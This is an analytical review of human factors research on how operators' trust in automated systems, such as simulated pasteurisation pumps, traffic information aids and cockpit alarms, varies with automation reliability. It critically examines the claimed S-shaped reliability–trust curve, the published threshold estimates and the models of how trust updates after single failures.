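# How trust in automation falls with reliability: the S-shaped reliability–trust curve in human supervisory control

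## Supervisory control, trust and the S-shaped curve

In supervisory control, a person monitors an automated system and intervenes when needed, as pilots do with autopilots and operators do in chemical plants and power stations. Whether the person leaves the automation running or takes over depends partly on trust. Since the 1980s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have asked how trust changes as automation becomes less reliable. A common answer is that trust stays high while reliability is high and drops quickly once reliability falls below some level, so a graph of trust against reliability is S-shaped.

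The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the supervisor's job as having a great deal of responsibility and very little to do. Wang and Kosowski's *Modelling Human Attributes in Autonomous Systems Operations* (2019) divides that job into planning the task, instructing the machine, monitoring it, taking over when necessary, and learning from experience. Research on trust is mostly about the fourth of these, taking over.

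Much of the laboratory work uses a simulated milk plant. Muir and Moray published the best-known experiments with it in 1996, and Jieun Lee rebuilt their plant at the University of Tsukuba for *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). Raw milk collects in a main vat. A pump sends it to a heater, and a three-way valve then sorts it by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 °C goes to the output vat, hotter milk has burned and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the main vat. The operator always sets the heater by hand, but repeatedly chooses whether to run the pump automatically or manually. In automatic mode, the pump matches its flow to the incoming milk, and in manual mode, the operator types in a target rate. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible while keeping the main vat near 500 litres. If the vat runs empty, the plant shuts down.

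Reliability is the share of occasions on which the automation performs its function correctly. This is easy to count for a device that gives advice. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) had 75 people pick out pictures they had seen earlier, with an automated aid recommending an answer on each of 40 trials. An aid with 70% reliability is right on about 28 of those trials. Reliability is harder to measure for a pump. In some of Jieun Lee's sessions the pump ran 10% above its target every time, and in others it missed by a small random amount. Such a pump could be counted as never correct or always nearly correct, depending on the tolerance someone chooses, so any reliability axis for a process plant depends on that choice.

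*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Most later work on automation has kept this definition. The milk plant meets both conditions, since the operator cannot be sure how the pump will respond and loses the whole plant if the vat empties. Experimenters usually measure trust by asking people to rate it. Jieun Lee's operators marked how much they trusted the pump on a 100 mm line from "none at all" to "extremely high".

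Reliance is the behaviour of using the automation or following its advice. In the plant, it is the proportion of time that the pump spends on automatic. Reliance may not match trust, because trust is an attitude and other factors also affect behaviour. Lee and See borrow a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour only as circumstances allow. An operator may trust the automatic pump but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. An operator who distrusts the pump may still run it on automatic for a few minutes to learn how it behaves.

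Reliance also depends on self-confidence, the operator's confidence in doing the task by hand. Someone with moderate trust in the pump will probably leave it on automatic if they doubt their own skill and take over if they don't. Self-confidence can also be inaccurate. Lee and See cite an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

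Trust and reliance were only weakly related in Jieun Lee's data. Twelve students took part, and Lee discarded the results of three who let the plant crash. Among the remaining nine, ratings of trust correlated with time on automatic at only 0.31, so trust accounted for about a tenth of the variation in use. Three of the nine ran the pump only by hand and another three ran it only on automatic, so the reliance of those six could not reflect any change in their trust during the experiment. John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, explained much more of the variation in use by adding self-confidence in a study of the same kind of plant. His time-series model combined trust, self-confidence and a fixed bias for each person, and accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. The biases account for part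 of this, so the figures do not measure how much trust explains alone.

Trust has a clearer relationship with reliance when people report their own reliance. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), people supervising a robot rated their trust and reliance after each block of trials. The typical reliance rating rose roughly linearly with the trust rating, though less consistently where trust was low. But because the same person gave both ratings at the same time, the reliance ratings may match the trust ratings more closely than they match the person's actual behaviour.

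Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis, perfect calibration is the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and points below it represent distrust, which can lead to disuse. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. It is low if trust changes only a little when capability ranges from poor to excellent. A person with low resolution can still be well calibrated at one level of capability.

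### The logistic curve

The usual formula for an S-shaped relation between trust and reliability is the logistic curve:

T(r) = L + (U − L) / (1 + exp(−k(r − m)))

Here r is reliability, from 0 to 1, and T is trust. L is the floor that trust approaches when the automation is very bad, and U is the ceiling. The midpoint m is the reliability at which trust is halfway between L and U. A larger steepness k means that trust falls over a narrower range of reliability. Trust drops from 90% to 10% of the way from L to U as reliability falls by about 4.4/k, and the slope at the midpoint is k(U − L)/4.

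Suppose trust runs from 0 to 100, the midpoint is 0.70 and the steepness is 20.

| Reliability | Trust | Trust lost over the last ten points of reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.8 | |
| 90% | 98.2 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 88.1 | 10.1 |
| 70% | 50.0 | 38.1 |
| 60% | 11.9 | 38.1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 10.1 |

In these numbers, trust appears to start falling when reliability is somewhere in the eighties, although the curve's midpoint is 70%. The visible start of a logistic decline always lies above its midpoint, and how far above depends on what counts as a start. Trust has lost a hundredth of its range when reliability has fallen to 93%, a twentieth at about 85% and a tenth at 81%, and the decline is steepening fastest at just under 77%. A researcher could report any of these as the reliability threshold, the level below which trust is said to fall rapidly. Lee and See list published estimates of 90%,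 70% and 60% for such a level, and part of that spread could come from differences in the criterion alone.

A logistic curve has no threshold in the strict sense. There is no reliability at which trust drops suddenly, as on a step, and no corner where a flat or nearly flat line turns steeply downward. In the example, each percentage point of reliability lost cuts the ratio of the trust remaining above the floor to the trust already lost from the ceiling, (T − L)/(U − T), by 18%, whether reliability falls from 96% to 95% or from 66% to 65%. The curve looks flat at the top only because the ratio there is so large that an 18% cut barely lowers trust.

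How much the difference matters depends on the steepness, k. With k at 200, trust in the example falls from 98 to 2 as reliability drops from 72% to 68%, and an experiment is unlikely to distinguish that from a step. With k at 5, trust is 73, 62, 50 and 38 at reliabilities of 90, 80, 70 and 60%, which is nearly a straight line. "S-shaped" can therefore describe anything from a near-step to a near-line, and the claim that trust follows a logistic curve is almost uninformative without a value for k.

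Much of this literature calls the S-curve a "logit function", but the logit is the inverse of the logistic function. The logit converts a proportion p between 0 and 1 into ln(p/(1 − p)), a number with no upper or lower limit, and the logistic function converts that number back to p. If trust is expressed as a fraction of its range, its logit is k(r − m), which is a straight line rather than an S-curve. Wang and Kosowski describe Clare's model of a vehicle operator, in which an "inverse logistic function" gives a value between 0 and 1. They must mean a logistic curve that falls from left to right, because a true inverse would not stay between those limits. Elsewhere they use "logistic" loosely, for sigmoid (S-shaped) functions in general.

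In the example, trust falls by less than two points as reliability drops from 100% to 90%, so resolution is poor in the range where most working automation operates. Between 75% and 65%, trust falls by 46 points, far more than capability does. If a rating of 80 meant the same as 80% capability, this operator would be miscalibrated, overtrusting the automation from just below perfect reliability down to about 76% and distrusting it below that. That is a large assumption, because nothing makes the units of a 100 mm rating line comparable with a success rate.

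### Two meanings of "collapse"

When writers say that trust collapses, they may mean that the curve is steep, so that people who work with 65% reliable automation trust it far less than people who work with 75% reliable automation. Or they may mean that trust falls quickly, within a few trials of a failure. Either can occur without the other.

The update rule that Wang and Kosowski report from Clare's model illustrates this. In each unit of time, trust changes by the gap between perceived capability (the operator's estimate of how well the automation can do the task) and present trust, divided by a constant called the trust change time. In both examples here, the operator perceives any change in reliability at once. In the first, trust follows reliability in a straight line, so that 95% reliability eventually produces a trust of 95, and the trust change time is two trials. If reliability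 falls from 95% to 65%, trust goes from 95 to 80, then 72.5, then about 69, so it collapses within three trials without an S-shaped curve. In the second, trust follows the steep curve from the table, and the trust change time is 20 trials. If reliability falls from 80% to 60%, trust will eventually fall from 88 to 12, but after five trials it has only reached 71.

The slow response in the second case is inertia, the dependence of present trust on earlier trust. John Lee found evidence of it in the first of his milk-plant experiments, where the effects of faults spread over several trials. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) lets the coefficients of the update switch between modes, so that trust can respond differently to good and bad performance. Although each mode is linear, a model of this kind can produce a sharp fall after bad performance and a slow climb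 after good, again without any S-shaped relation to reliability.

Researchers can easily confuse the two meanings because most experiments measure trust once, at the end. Yang and colleagues call this the snapshot view and point out that two people can have the same trust at one moment while their trust is changing in different ways. If people's trust is still adjusting to a change in reliability, a snapshot will give a curve, but its shape will depend partly on when the experiment ended.

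### Four relations called "the curve"

Four different relations get called the reliability–trust curve or something close to it.

- Trust against reliability is how highly people rate their trust at each share of correct performance; in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, for instance, ratings after 40 trials were about 1.3 points higher for each extra percentage point of reliability.
- Perceived capability against performance shortfall is how able the operator thinks the automation is, given how far it has fallen short of what the operator expected, and it is where Clare's model has its logistic function.
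- Use of automation against trust minus self-confidence is how much the operator leaves to the automation, given how far trust in it exceeds confidence in working by hand, and researchers have fitted a logistic curve to this as well.
- Failure reports against loss of reliability is how often people report that the automation has failed as its reliability declines.

Their midpoints are not interchangeable, because 70% reliability and zero on a scale of trust minus self-confidence are values of different quantities in different units. A reliability threshold may also concern something other than trust. Yang and colleagues set their aid's reliability at 70, 80 and 90% because a meta-analysis by Wickens and Dixon had put the point below which using automation may harm performance at 70%. That threshold concerns how well people do the task with the aid, and people could in principle go on trusting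 an aid that made their performance worse.

Reliability also affects use through trust. Suppose trust declines in a straight line as reliability falls, and operators switch abruptly to manual control once their trust drops below their self-confidence. A graph of use against reliability will then show a sharp S, even though the graph of trust is a straight line. An observer who saw only the switching and took it as a measure of trust would wrongly conclude that trust had collapsed.

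## Evidence that trust drops sharply below some reliability

Lee and See's three estimates of the reliability threshold come from different studies: 90% from Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000), 70% from Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz (1997), and 60% from Fox (1996). They call trust a non-linear function of how well automation performs, and write that the reliability below which trust drops off seems to depend heavily on the system and its setting.

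A few lines later they conclude that no single level of reliability leads to distrust and disuse. Trust depends on when failures happen, how serious their consequences are, and whether the person expected them. They cite experiments in which a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large but constant error. An operator can learn to correct for a constant error, such as a pump that always runs 10% fast. They also cite Riley's finding that people rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. If this is right, people could have high or low trust in a system that is 80% reliable, depending on what happens in the other 20% of cases.

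Even for one system in one setting, an experiment can only find a bend in the curve if it measures trust at three or more levels of reliability, because a straight line passes through any two points. With three levels, a researcher can check whether trust falls faster over the lower stretch of reliability than over the upper one. But the curve will still look straight or flat if the levels all lie above the bend or are too far apart around it.

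### The 90% estimate

Moray, Inagaki and Itoh studied how people manage faults in time-critical tasks using adaptive automation, which takes on more or less of the work as circumstances change. A year earlier, in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) had analysed people's ratings of automation that could make decisions itself when time was short. Trust was higher when reliability was higher. When the automation took safety actions and the operator could not intervene, trust held steady if the automation was completely reliable, but tended to fall if it was highly, though not completely, reliable.

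This result fits poorly with a steep logistic curve, which is nearly flat at the top, so the first few errors should barely reduce trust. If trust starts to fall as soon as the automation is less than perfect, the curve has no flat top, or only a very short one. However, the declines that Itoh and colleagues describe are changes in ratings over time, and a rating that is still falling does not show where it will settle.

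To show that trust drops off at 90% reliability, a researcher needs to test at least two levels at or above 90%, to establish that trust is nearly flat there, and at least one level below. The flat part can be no more than ten percentage points wide, and the evidence for it comes from very few errors. For example, automation that handles 20 faults with 90% reliability gets two wrong.

Itoh and colleagues also found that trust fell when people disagreed with the automation, even if the automation was correct. An operator who wrongly disagrees will count more failures than the experimenter does. If the automation is right 95% of the time and the operator wrongly disputes another 5% of its decisions, the experimenter would plot the operator's trust at 95% reliability, while the operator would be reacting to automation that seems 90% reliable. This gap presumably depends on how hard the automation's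 decisions are to judge, so the same person could have different apparent thresholds in different tasks.

### The 70% estimate

In *Driver Acceptance of Unreliable Traffic Information in Familiar and Unfamiliar Settings*, Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz asked how reliable traffic information must be for drivers to trust and accept it. The full account of the experiment is in the Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1998). Forty-eight people aged 18 to 35, all used to driving in Seattle, each made four simulated trips. Two were through Seattle and two through "New City", an invented place the researchers made by rotating Seattle's road network 90 degrees and showing video of other streets.

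Each trip had seven stretches of road. Before driving a stretch, the driver had to ask the system whether traffic there was light or heavy. Drivers started each trip with a $15 bonus and lost half of what remained each time they ran into heavy traffic, plus smaller amounts for choosing slow routes. After each stretch, they rated their trust in the system from 0 to 100.

The information was always accurate on the first two trips. On the other two, half of the drivers had a system that was correct for five of seven stretches of road (71%), and the other half had one that was correct for three of seven (43%). Trust was lower when the information was inaccurate, and lower at 43% than at 71%. The Federal Highway Administration report gives the average ratings for each accuracy level only in graphs, but it lists the averages for two kinds of error. Trust was 71.3 with harmless errors, where the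 system warned of heavy traffic and the road was clear, and 68.8 with harmful ones, where the system reported a clear road and traffic was heavy. The difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers judged 71% accuracy acceptable and 43% unacceptable, and recommended that designers aim for more than 71%. So the 70% estimate is the lower of two tested levels that drivers would accept. Nobody measured trust between 71% and 43%, so a sharp drop, if there is one, could be anywhere in that range. The researchers called for further research on it.

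The three reliability levels (100%, 71% and 43%) are almost evenly spaced, so if trust declined in a straight line, it would fall about twice as far from 100% to 43% as from 100% to 71%. The published test shows only that trust fell further at 43% than at 71%, which is consistent with either a straight line or a curve.

These levels would also have been a poor choice for detecting a bend at 70%. The logistic curve with a midpoint of 70% and a steepness of 20 gives a trust of 99.8 at full accuracy, 55.0 at 71% and 0.4 at 43%. Trust falls by about 45 points between the first two levels and 55 between the last two, so a steep S-curve looks almost straight. The bend would be obvious only if the midpoint were well below 70%. With a midpoint of 57%, trust would be 94 at 71% accuracy and 6 at 43%. If the drivers' trust had held up at 71% and collapsed by 43%, that would therefore suggest a midpoint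 between those two levels and well below 70%.

One of the other ratings does seem to fall more steeply at lower accuracy. Drivers rated how well the system's information had met their expectations about traffic, and inaccuracy had no effect on this rating at 71% accuracy but lowered it at 43%. However, meeting expectations isn't the same as trust, and the pattern of errors differed between the groups. The system was wrong about the second and sixth stretches of road at 71%, and about the second, fourth, fifth and sixth at 43%, so drivers in the 43% group had three errors in a row. The larger effect at 43% could come from that run of errors as much as from the lower accuracy.

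#### Familiar and unfamiliar cities

Drivers trusted the system about equally in the two cities, but they trusted themselves more in Seattle, the city they knew. Their self-confidence averaged 76.6 there and 71.7 in New City. Trust minus self-confidence was therefore lower in Seattle, and it dropped below zero only there, when the information was inaccurate. Drivers also used the system less effectively in Seattle. With fully accurate information, they lost an average of $10.34 per trip there and $8.67 in New City, although they asked for information about equally often.

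If the threshold were defined as the reliability at which drivers prefer their own judgement, it would thus be higher in Seattle, even though trust in the system was the same. The word "acceptable" should be used carefully because in this experiment it covers several measures, including one that depends on how highly drivers rate their own ability.

According to Lee and See, the study showed that errors reduced trust and reliance more in the familiar city. The statistical tests in the Federal Highway Administration report do not support this for trust. In both cities, trust fell more when the information was 43% accurate than when it was 71% accurate, and inaccuracy did not detectably change the difference between the cities in trust minus self-confidence. Financial losses rose less in Seattle than in New City when the information became inaccurate, probably because losses in Seattle were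 already close to the maximum of $13 per trip.

### The 60% estimate

The source for 60% is a two-page conference paper with no results. In *The Effects of Information Accuracy on User Trust and Compliance*, Fox (1996) proposed a driving-simulator experiment. Drivers would make four trips, each with ten forks in the road. One branch of each fork would be congested, and a navigation system would advise drivers which branch to take. Its advice would be right 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the time, depending on the trip. One group would get these levels in ascending order, another in descending order, and a third in the order 60%, 40%, 100%, 80%. Drivers would report their trust at every fork and at the end of each trip.

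The threshold in this paper is a hypothesis. Fox took it from Muir's theory of trust in automation, in which users trust a system that performs above a minimum standard and do not trust one that performs below it. Trust would therefore change in a step, which is sharper than any logistic curve. Fox also wrote that earlier studies had revealed such a minimum for traffic information, and cited two, one of which was a 1994 experiment by Kantowitz and colleagues. According to the Federal Highway Administration, that experiment compared information that was 100% accurate with information that was 77% accurate, and drivers kept using the system in both cases, so it seems unlikely to have revealed a minimum.

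Fox and Boehm-Davis published a 1998 paper on how drivers' age and the accuracy of congestion information affect trust and compliance, the same two factors as in the proposal. The 60% figure may actually come from that paper, which Lee and See also cite, though not for a threshold. Four levels are enough to show a bend, but they are 20 points apart, too far to locate it precisely. A sudden drop at either 78% or 62% would appear as a difference between the 80% trip and the 60% trip.

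The task matters here too. At a fork with one clear branch and one congested branch, a coin toss is right half the time. Advice with 60% accuracy is barely better than that, and advice with 40% accuracy is worse, since a driver who always did the opposite would avoid congestion 60% of the time. The 43% condition in the Seattle experiment has the same problem, because the system could only report traffic as light or heavy. If trust in these systems drops near 60%, it may be because drivers notice that the advice has stopped being useful. In a task with ten possible answers, a system that was right 60% of the time could still be very helpful, so there would be no reason to expect trust to drop at the same point.

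Lee and See attribute the spread in reported thresholds, from 90% to 60%, to differences between systems and settings. Some of it could equally come from which reliability levels researchers happened to test. Kantowitz and colleagues, for example, could not have reported a threshold of 60% because they tested no level near it.

### What two levels cannot show

Many later experiments compare just two levels of reliability. In *Got Info?*, drivers had an in-car information system that was either 100% or 70% accurate, and trusted the less accurate one less. Other researchers compared 70% with 90% in a task with a simulated swarm of vehicles, and 67% with 100% in a task with a simulated squad of soldiers. Trust was higher at the higher level both times. These experiments are good evidence that reliability affects trust, but with only two levels each, they can't show whether the relation is a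 straight line or a curve.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment, in which 193 people chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 120 missions. An automated aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable recommended one of the vehicles. Some people also saw how the aid had calculated its scores. At the end, everyone rated their trust on six items, each from 1 to 5. The average was 2.30 for the 65% aid and 3.14 for the 90% aid, with standard deviations of about 0.7. Showing the calculations made no difference to trust. With only two reliability levels, the experiment cannot show whether trust falls sharply or gradually between them.

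The gap of 0.84 is large for this kind of experiment, but the three curves below all pass through both averages. The first is a straight line. The second is a logistic curve with a midpoint of 86.2%, a steepness of 22.6, a floor of 2.29 and a ceiling of 3.50. The third is also logistic, with a midpoint of 62.9%, a steepness of 19.8, a floor of 1 and a ceiling of 3.15.

| Reliability | Straight line | Logistic, midpoint 86.2% | Logistic, midpoint 62.9% |
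|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.48 | 3.45 | 3.15 |
| 90% (tested) | 3.14 | 3.14 | 3.14 |
| 80% | 2.80 | 2.53 | 3.08 |
| 65% (tested) | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 1.80 | 2.29 | 1.16 |

If the midpoint is 62.9%, trust would hardly fall as the aid's reliability dropped from 90% to 80%. If it is 86.2%, most of the fall in trust would have happened by 80%, and lowering reliability below 65% would change almost nothing. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to release an aid that is 80% reliable. Testing a third group of about 95 people at 80% would probably have shown which curve was right, because the three curves differ by at least 0.27 there and the average for a group of that size has a standard error of about 0.07.

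Some of the 0.84 may also come from lower ratings prompted by the instructions, rather than from reliability itself. The 65% group read that the aid was "only reasonably reliable" and that errors might be relatively common, while the 90% group read that it was highly reliable. Gegoff and colleagues also counted the aid as unreliable on any mission where it gave inaccurate information, even if Plan A was still the right choice, so the 65% group's aid gave the right recommendation more than 65% of the time.

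Use of the aid did not follow trust very closely. People who could see the calculations trusted the 65% aid much less than the 90% aid, but reliability had no significant effect on how often they both accepted correct advice and judged its accuracy properly. Measuring only their acceptance of good advice might therefore have suggested that reliability hardly affects trust.

### Experiments with more levels

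Some researchers vary reliability within a session, which lets them test more levels with fewer people. Trust has changed surprisingly little in these studies. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (2024), 80 people were split into two groups, and the automation's reliability rose from block to block for one group and fell for the other. Trust on a scale from 0 to 100 did not differ between the groups or between the blocks. If trust had followed reliability, it would have risen in one group and fallen in the other, but there was no sign of the strong interaction between group and block that this would have produced (F = 0.47, p = 0.74).

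*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) used a similar design and gave people immediate feedback on their performance. Here the initial reliability did affect trust. Trust then declined in both groups, even the one whose automation was improving, and did not follow the changes in reliability. People's performance did follow them, so the changes were large enough to affect the task.

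These declines don't show whether trust falls in a straight line or an S-shaped curve, since trust barely responded to the current level of reliability. If all the levels lay on the flat top of an S-shaped curve, that would explain the unchanging ratings in the 2024 experiment but not the 2025 one, where trust fell even as reliability improved. Inertia could explain both results, because people who rate trust after every block may still be reacting to earlier blocks. The order in which people experience the levels also affects their ratings, so a series of ratings from one person isn't equivalent to ratings from separate groups who each know only one level.

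Other experiments find that trust responds to accuracy. In *Trust and reliance based on system accuracy*, Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues found that users of a simulated quality-monitoring system correctly perceived its accuracy and adjusted their trust. Yang and colleagues tested levels of 70%, 80% and 90%, and summarised the relation after 40 trials as a straight line. These levels are close enough together to reveal a bend between 70% and 90%, but the experiment could not have detected a drop below 70%.

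People often see an AI model's published accuracy before they see the model at work. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, found that both the stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected their trust, and that the effect of the stated figure could change with what they observed. Trust therefore does not follow a single curve against accuracy. People might trust a model with an observed accuracy of 80% differently depending on whether its developer had promised 95% or 70%.

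Barg-Walkow and Rogers found something similar for perceived reliability in a simulated warehouse. They told people that the automation was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, though it was 75% reliable for everyone. Those told 60% or 75% underestimated its actual reliability, and those told 90% estimated it more accurately. If trust depends on perceived reliability, changing the instructions alone could move a threshold.

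### The 70% break-even point for performance

Wickens and Dixon published a meta-analysis in 2007 of automation that helps people diagnose a situation, such as an alarm or a target detector. They found that people tend to perform better with such an aid than without it when its reliability is above about 70%, and worse when it is below that. This figure is separate from the similar one from the Seattle experiment. It is based on 35 data points from 20 studies. Each point compares how well people performed with an aid of a certain reliability against how well they performed without it. Wickens and Dixon fitted a regression line to the benefit of having the aid as a function of its reliability, and the 70% figure is where that line crosses zero.

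The 70% threshold marks only the point where a benefit to performance turns into a cost, and the line has the same slope there as everywhere else. Because the figure concerns performance, it is not evidence that trust collapses below 70%, or that any S-shaped curve of trust has its midpoint there.

The break-even point is also less precise than a round number makes it look. It depends on both the slope and the height of the line, and when the slope is shallow, a small error in height moves it a long way. If performance improved by 1% for every two points of reliability, a line that was 3% too high would put the break-even point six points too low. Several of the 35 data points must come from the same studies, so they provide less evidence than 35 independent results would. Even sources close to the analysis report different values. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences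 of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, also from 2007, put the threshold at around 75%, and more recent papers give a range of 70–75%.

In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested aids on either side of this range. They asked 36 students to decide quickly whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. In separate sessions, the students worked alone, with an aid that was right 82% of the time, and with one that was right 50% of the time. They responded more slowly with the 50% aid than with no aid, as expected below the break-even point. But the 82% aid did not make them significantly faster than working alone.

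Zhang and colleagues also compared the distributions of response times with and without an aid. They took the logarithm of the proportion of responses completed by each moment, then divided the value for unaided trials by the value for aided trials. A ratio above 1 means the aid speeds people up, and a ratio below 1 means it slows them down. When the aid's suggestion was correct, the ratio was generally about 1, so even correct suggestions did not improve efficiency, although the aids still helped people in difficult tasks.

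The experiment supports the idea that a bad enough aid is worse than none. It provides little evidence about 70% reliability, because it compared an 82% reliable aid with a 50% reliable one, which was no better than chance. The exclusions may also have affected the results. The researchers left out four people who were wrong on more than half of the difficult trials where the 82% aid misled them, judging that they were not engaging with the task, but these were also the people who followed the aid most faithfully. In a second experiment, aids of different reliability appeared in random order. Reliability then had less effect on performance, and the correctness of each suggestion had more. People apparently need a chance to learn how reliable an aid is before its reliability can make much difference.

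A single reliability figure also doesn't show the mix of errors, which can affect how people respond to an alarm and how much it helps them. In the cockpit experiments of Wickens and Colcombe, an alarm warned student pilots of possible collisions while they did a tracking task. Two versions of the alarm were each correct on 60 of 80 events, or 75%. One missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms, and the other missed 4 and gave 16 false alarms. Pilots complied less with the version that gave more false alarms, yet did better on the tracking task when using it.

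Wickens and Colcombe note that people may keep depending on an aid even when its reliability is below the threshold and they would do better to ignore it. One reason is that the aid saves effort they can spend on other tasks. Another is that the alternative may be worse. *Understanding Is Key* describes operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant who turned to unreliable automation during faults, when they could no longer manage the plant by hand.

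The break-even point must depend on how well someone would do alone. An aid that is right 65% of the time can help a person who is right 55% of the time, but mostly hinders one who is right 95% of the time. The average over 20 studies is therefore a poor guide to the reliability below which a particular operator would be better off without the automation, and a worse guide to the reliability at which that operator would stop trusting it.

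## What a single failure does to trust

A reliability figure summarises many trials, but operators experience failures one at a time and can revise their trust after each. Tracking those revisions requires a rating after every trial instead of one at the end. Lee and Moray collected such ratings in 1992 using a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which could be run automatically or manually. Operators completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each.

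A pump failed to respond accurately on trial 26, and a second fault appeared on trial 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump was working and dropped sharply after each fault. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) reports that the pump failed for one trial on one day and for every trial on another, so one fault was temporary and the other lasting. This difference affects where the experiment falls on a reliability axis. Yang and colleagues describe it as two failures in 50 trials, which makes the pump 96% reliable, but the figure is much lower if every trial with the lasting fault counts as a failure.

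The wording of the ratings may also have affected the results. Lee and Moray told operators that they would assess the plant's performance by its predictability and dependability, and by their faith and trust in it. Dekarske and colleagues suspect that this led operators to tie their trust closely to how well the plant was running.

### Lee and Moray's equation

Lee and Moray used time-series analysis to predict trust on one trial from events on that trial and the one before. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, adapted the result for the US Air Force and give its coefficients:

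T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1)

T(t) is trust on trial t, on the scale from 1 to 10. P is performance, the combined output of the operator and the automation as a percentage of the best possible. F is a code for the size of the fault: 0 for no fault, 1 for a 15% error, 2 for 20%, 3 for 30% and 4 for 35%. The full model also has a random term for variation the other terms don't explain.

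The first term carries 57% of any change in trust over to the next trial. The second lowers trust immediately, by about three quarters of a point for each step in the fault code. The third restores 40% of that drop one trial later, so after a fault that lasts one trial, only 17% of the direct loss remains on the next trial instead of 57%. Lost performance has a longer after-effect. A drop of ten percentage points in performance lowers trust by 0.62 points at once, and 36% of that loss remains on the next trial. After that, what remains of either effect shrinks by 43% per trial.

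Suppose the plant normally runs at 80% of its best performance, which gives a steady trust of 9.1. A 30% fault then lowers performance to 60% for as long as it lasts.

| Trial | Trust, one-trial fault | Trust, lasting fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| First trial with the fault | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| One trial later | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Two trials later | 8.6 | 4.4 |
| Three trials later | 8.8 | 4.1 |
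| Eventually | 9.1 | 3.7 |

After one trial, the ratings are not enough to tell a passing fault from a lasting one. The passing fault leaves trust slightly lower, but this effect fades over several trials. The lasting fault keeps lowering trust, although almost two thirds of the eventual fall comes on the first trial. Real operators can do better than the last column shows, because they can learn to work around a constant fault. If they brought performance back to 80% while the fault continued, their trust would eventually reach about 6.0, according to the equation.

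The equation goes back only one trial because adding earlier trials did not improve the fit. Faults can still affect trust over several trials, as John Lee found, because trust on the previous trial already reflects the trials before it. Dekarske and colleagues found similar inertia when 80 people searched a grid for odd circles alongside automated searchers that reported 20%, 50% or 100% of what they found. Adding memory of earlier trials improved the predictions of trust for the group whose searchers varied in capability from one trial to the next. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* allows for a longer memory and different coefficients for each supervisor.

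The high figures that John Lee reported are for a model of use, not of trust, so it is easy to overstate how well the equation fits. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) tested a model of the same type on people working with a robot, after reducing its inputs to the robot's record of success and failure. Its typical error was about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their own non-linear model did better.

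One reason they give is that a linear equation can predict trust beyond the ends of the scale, so its predictions must be cut off there. In Lee and Moray's equation, too, trust settles at 11.4 out of 10 when there are no faults and performance is perfect.

The equation also cannot show whether trust follows an S-shaped curve. A given fault lowers trust by the same amount whether trust stands at 9 or at 4. The fault codes are also unevenly spaced, so going from a 15% to a 20% error lowers trust as much as going from 20% to 30%. That pattern comes from the coding and is not evidence about the operators. Raeth and Reising acknowledged the risk of treating ordered codes as measurements when they converted the codes into a continuous scale for their cockpit model.

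### Gains after successes, losses after failures

Lee and Moray's operators met only two faults, too few to compare different kinds of failure. In Yang and colleagues' memory task, the aid made 4, 8 or 12 errors, depending on its reliability. On each trial, people first chose between two pictures on their own, then saw the aid's recommendation and made a final choice. They learned whether that choice was correct and marked their trust in the aid on a line scored from 0 to 100. This design separates the aid's errors from the person's own.

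| First answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

The other two combinations were too rare to analyse. A wrong recommendation lowered trust roughly two to four times as much as a right one raised it. The losses also varied more from person to person, with standard deviations above 4 points, compared with less than 2 for the gains.

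Trust fell by 5.0 points when the aid's error led a person to abandon a correct answer, but by 3.7 when the person ignored the aid and was right. The aid was equally wrong in both cases, so people were judging it partly by the outcome. Likewise, a correct recommendation raised trust more among people whose own answer had been wrong.

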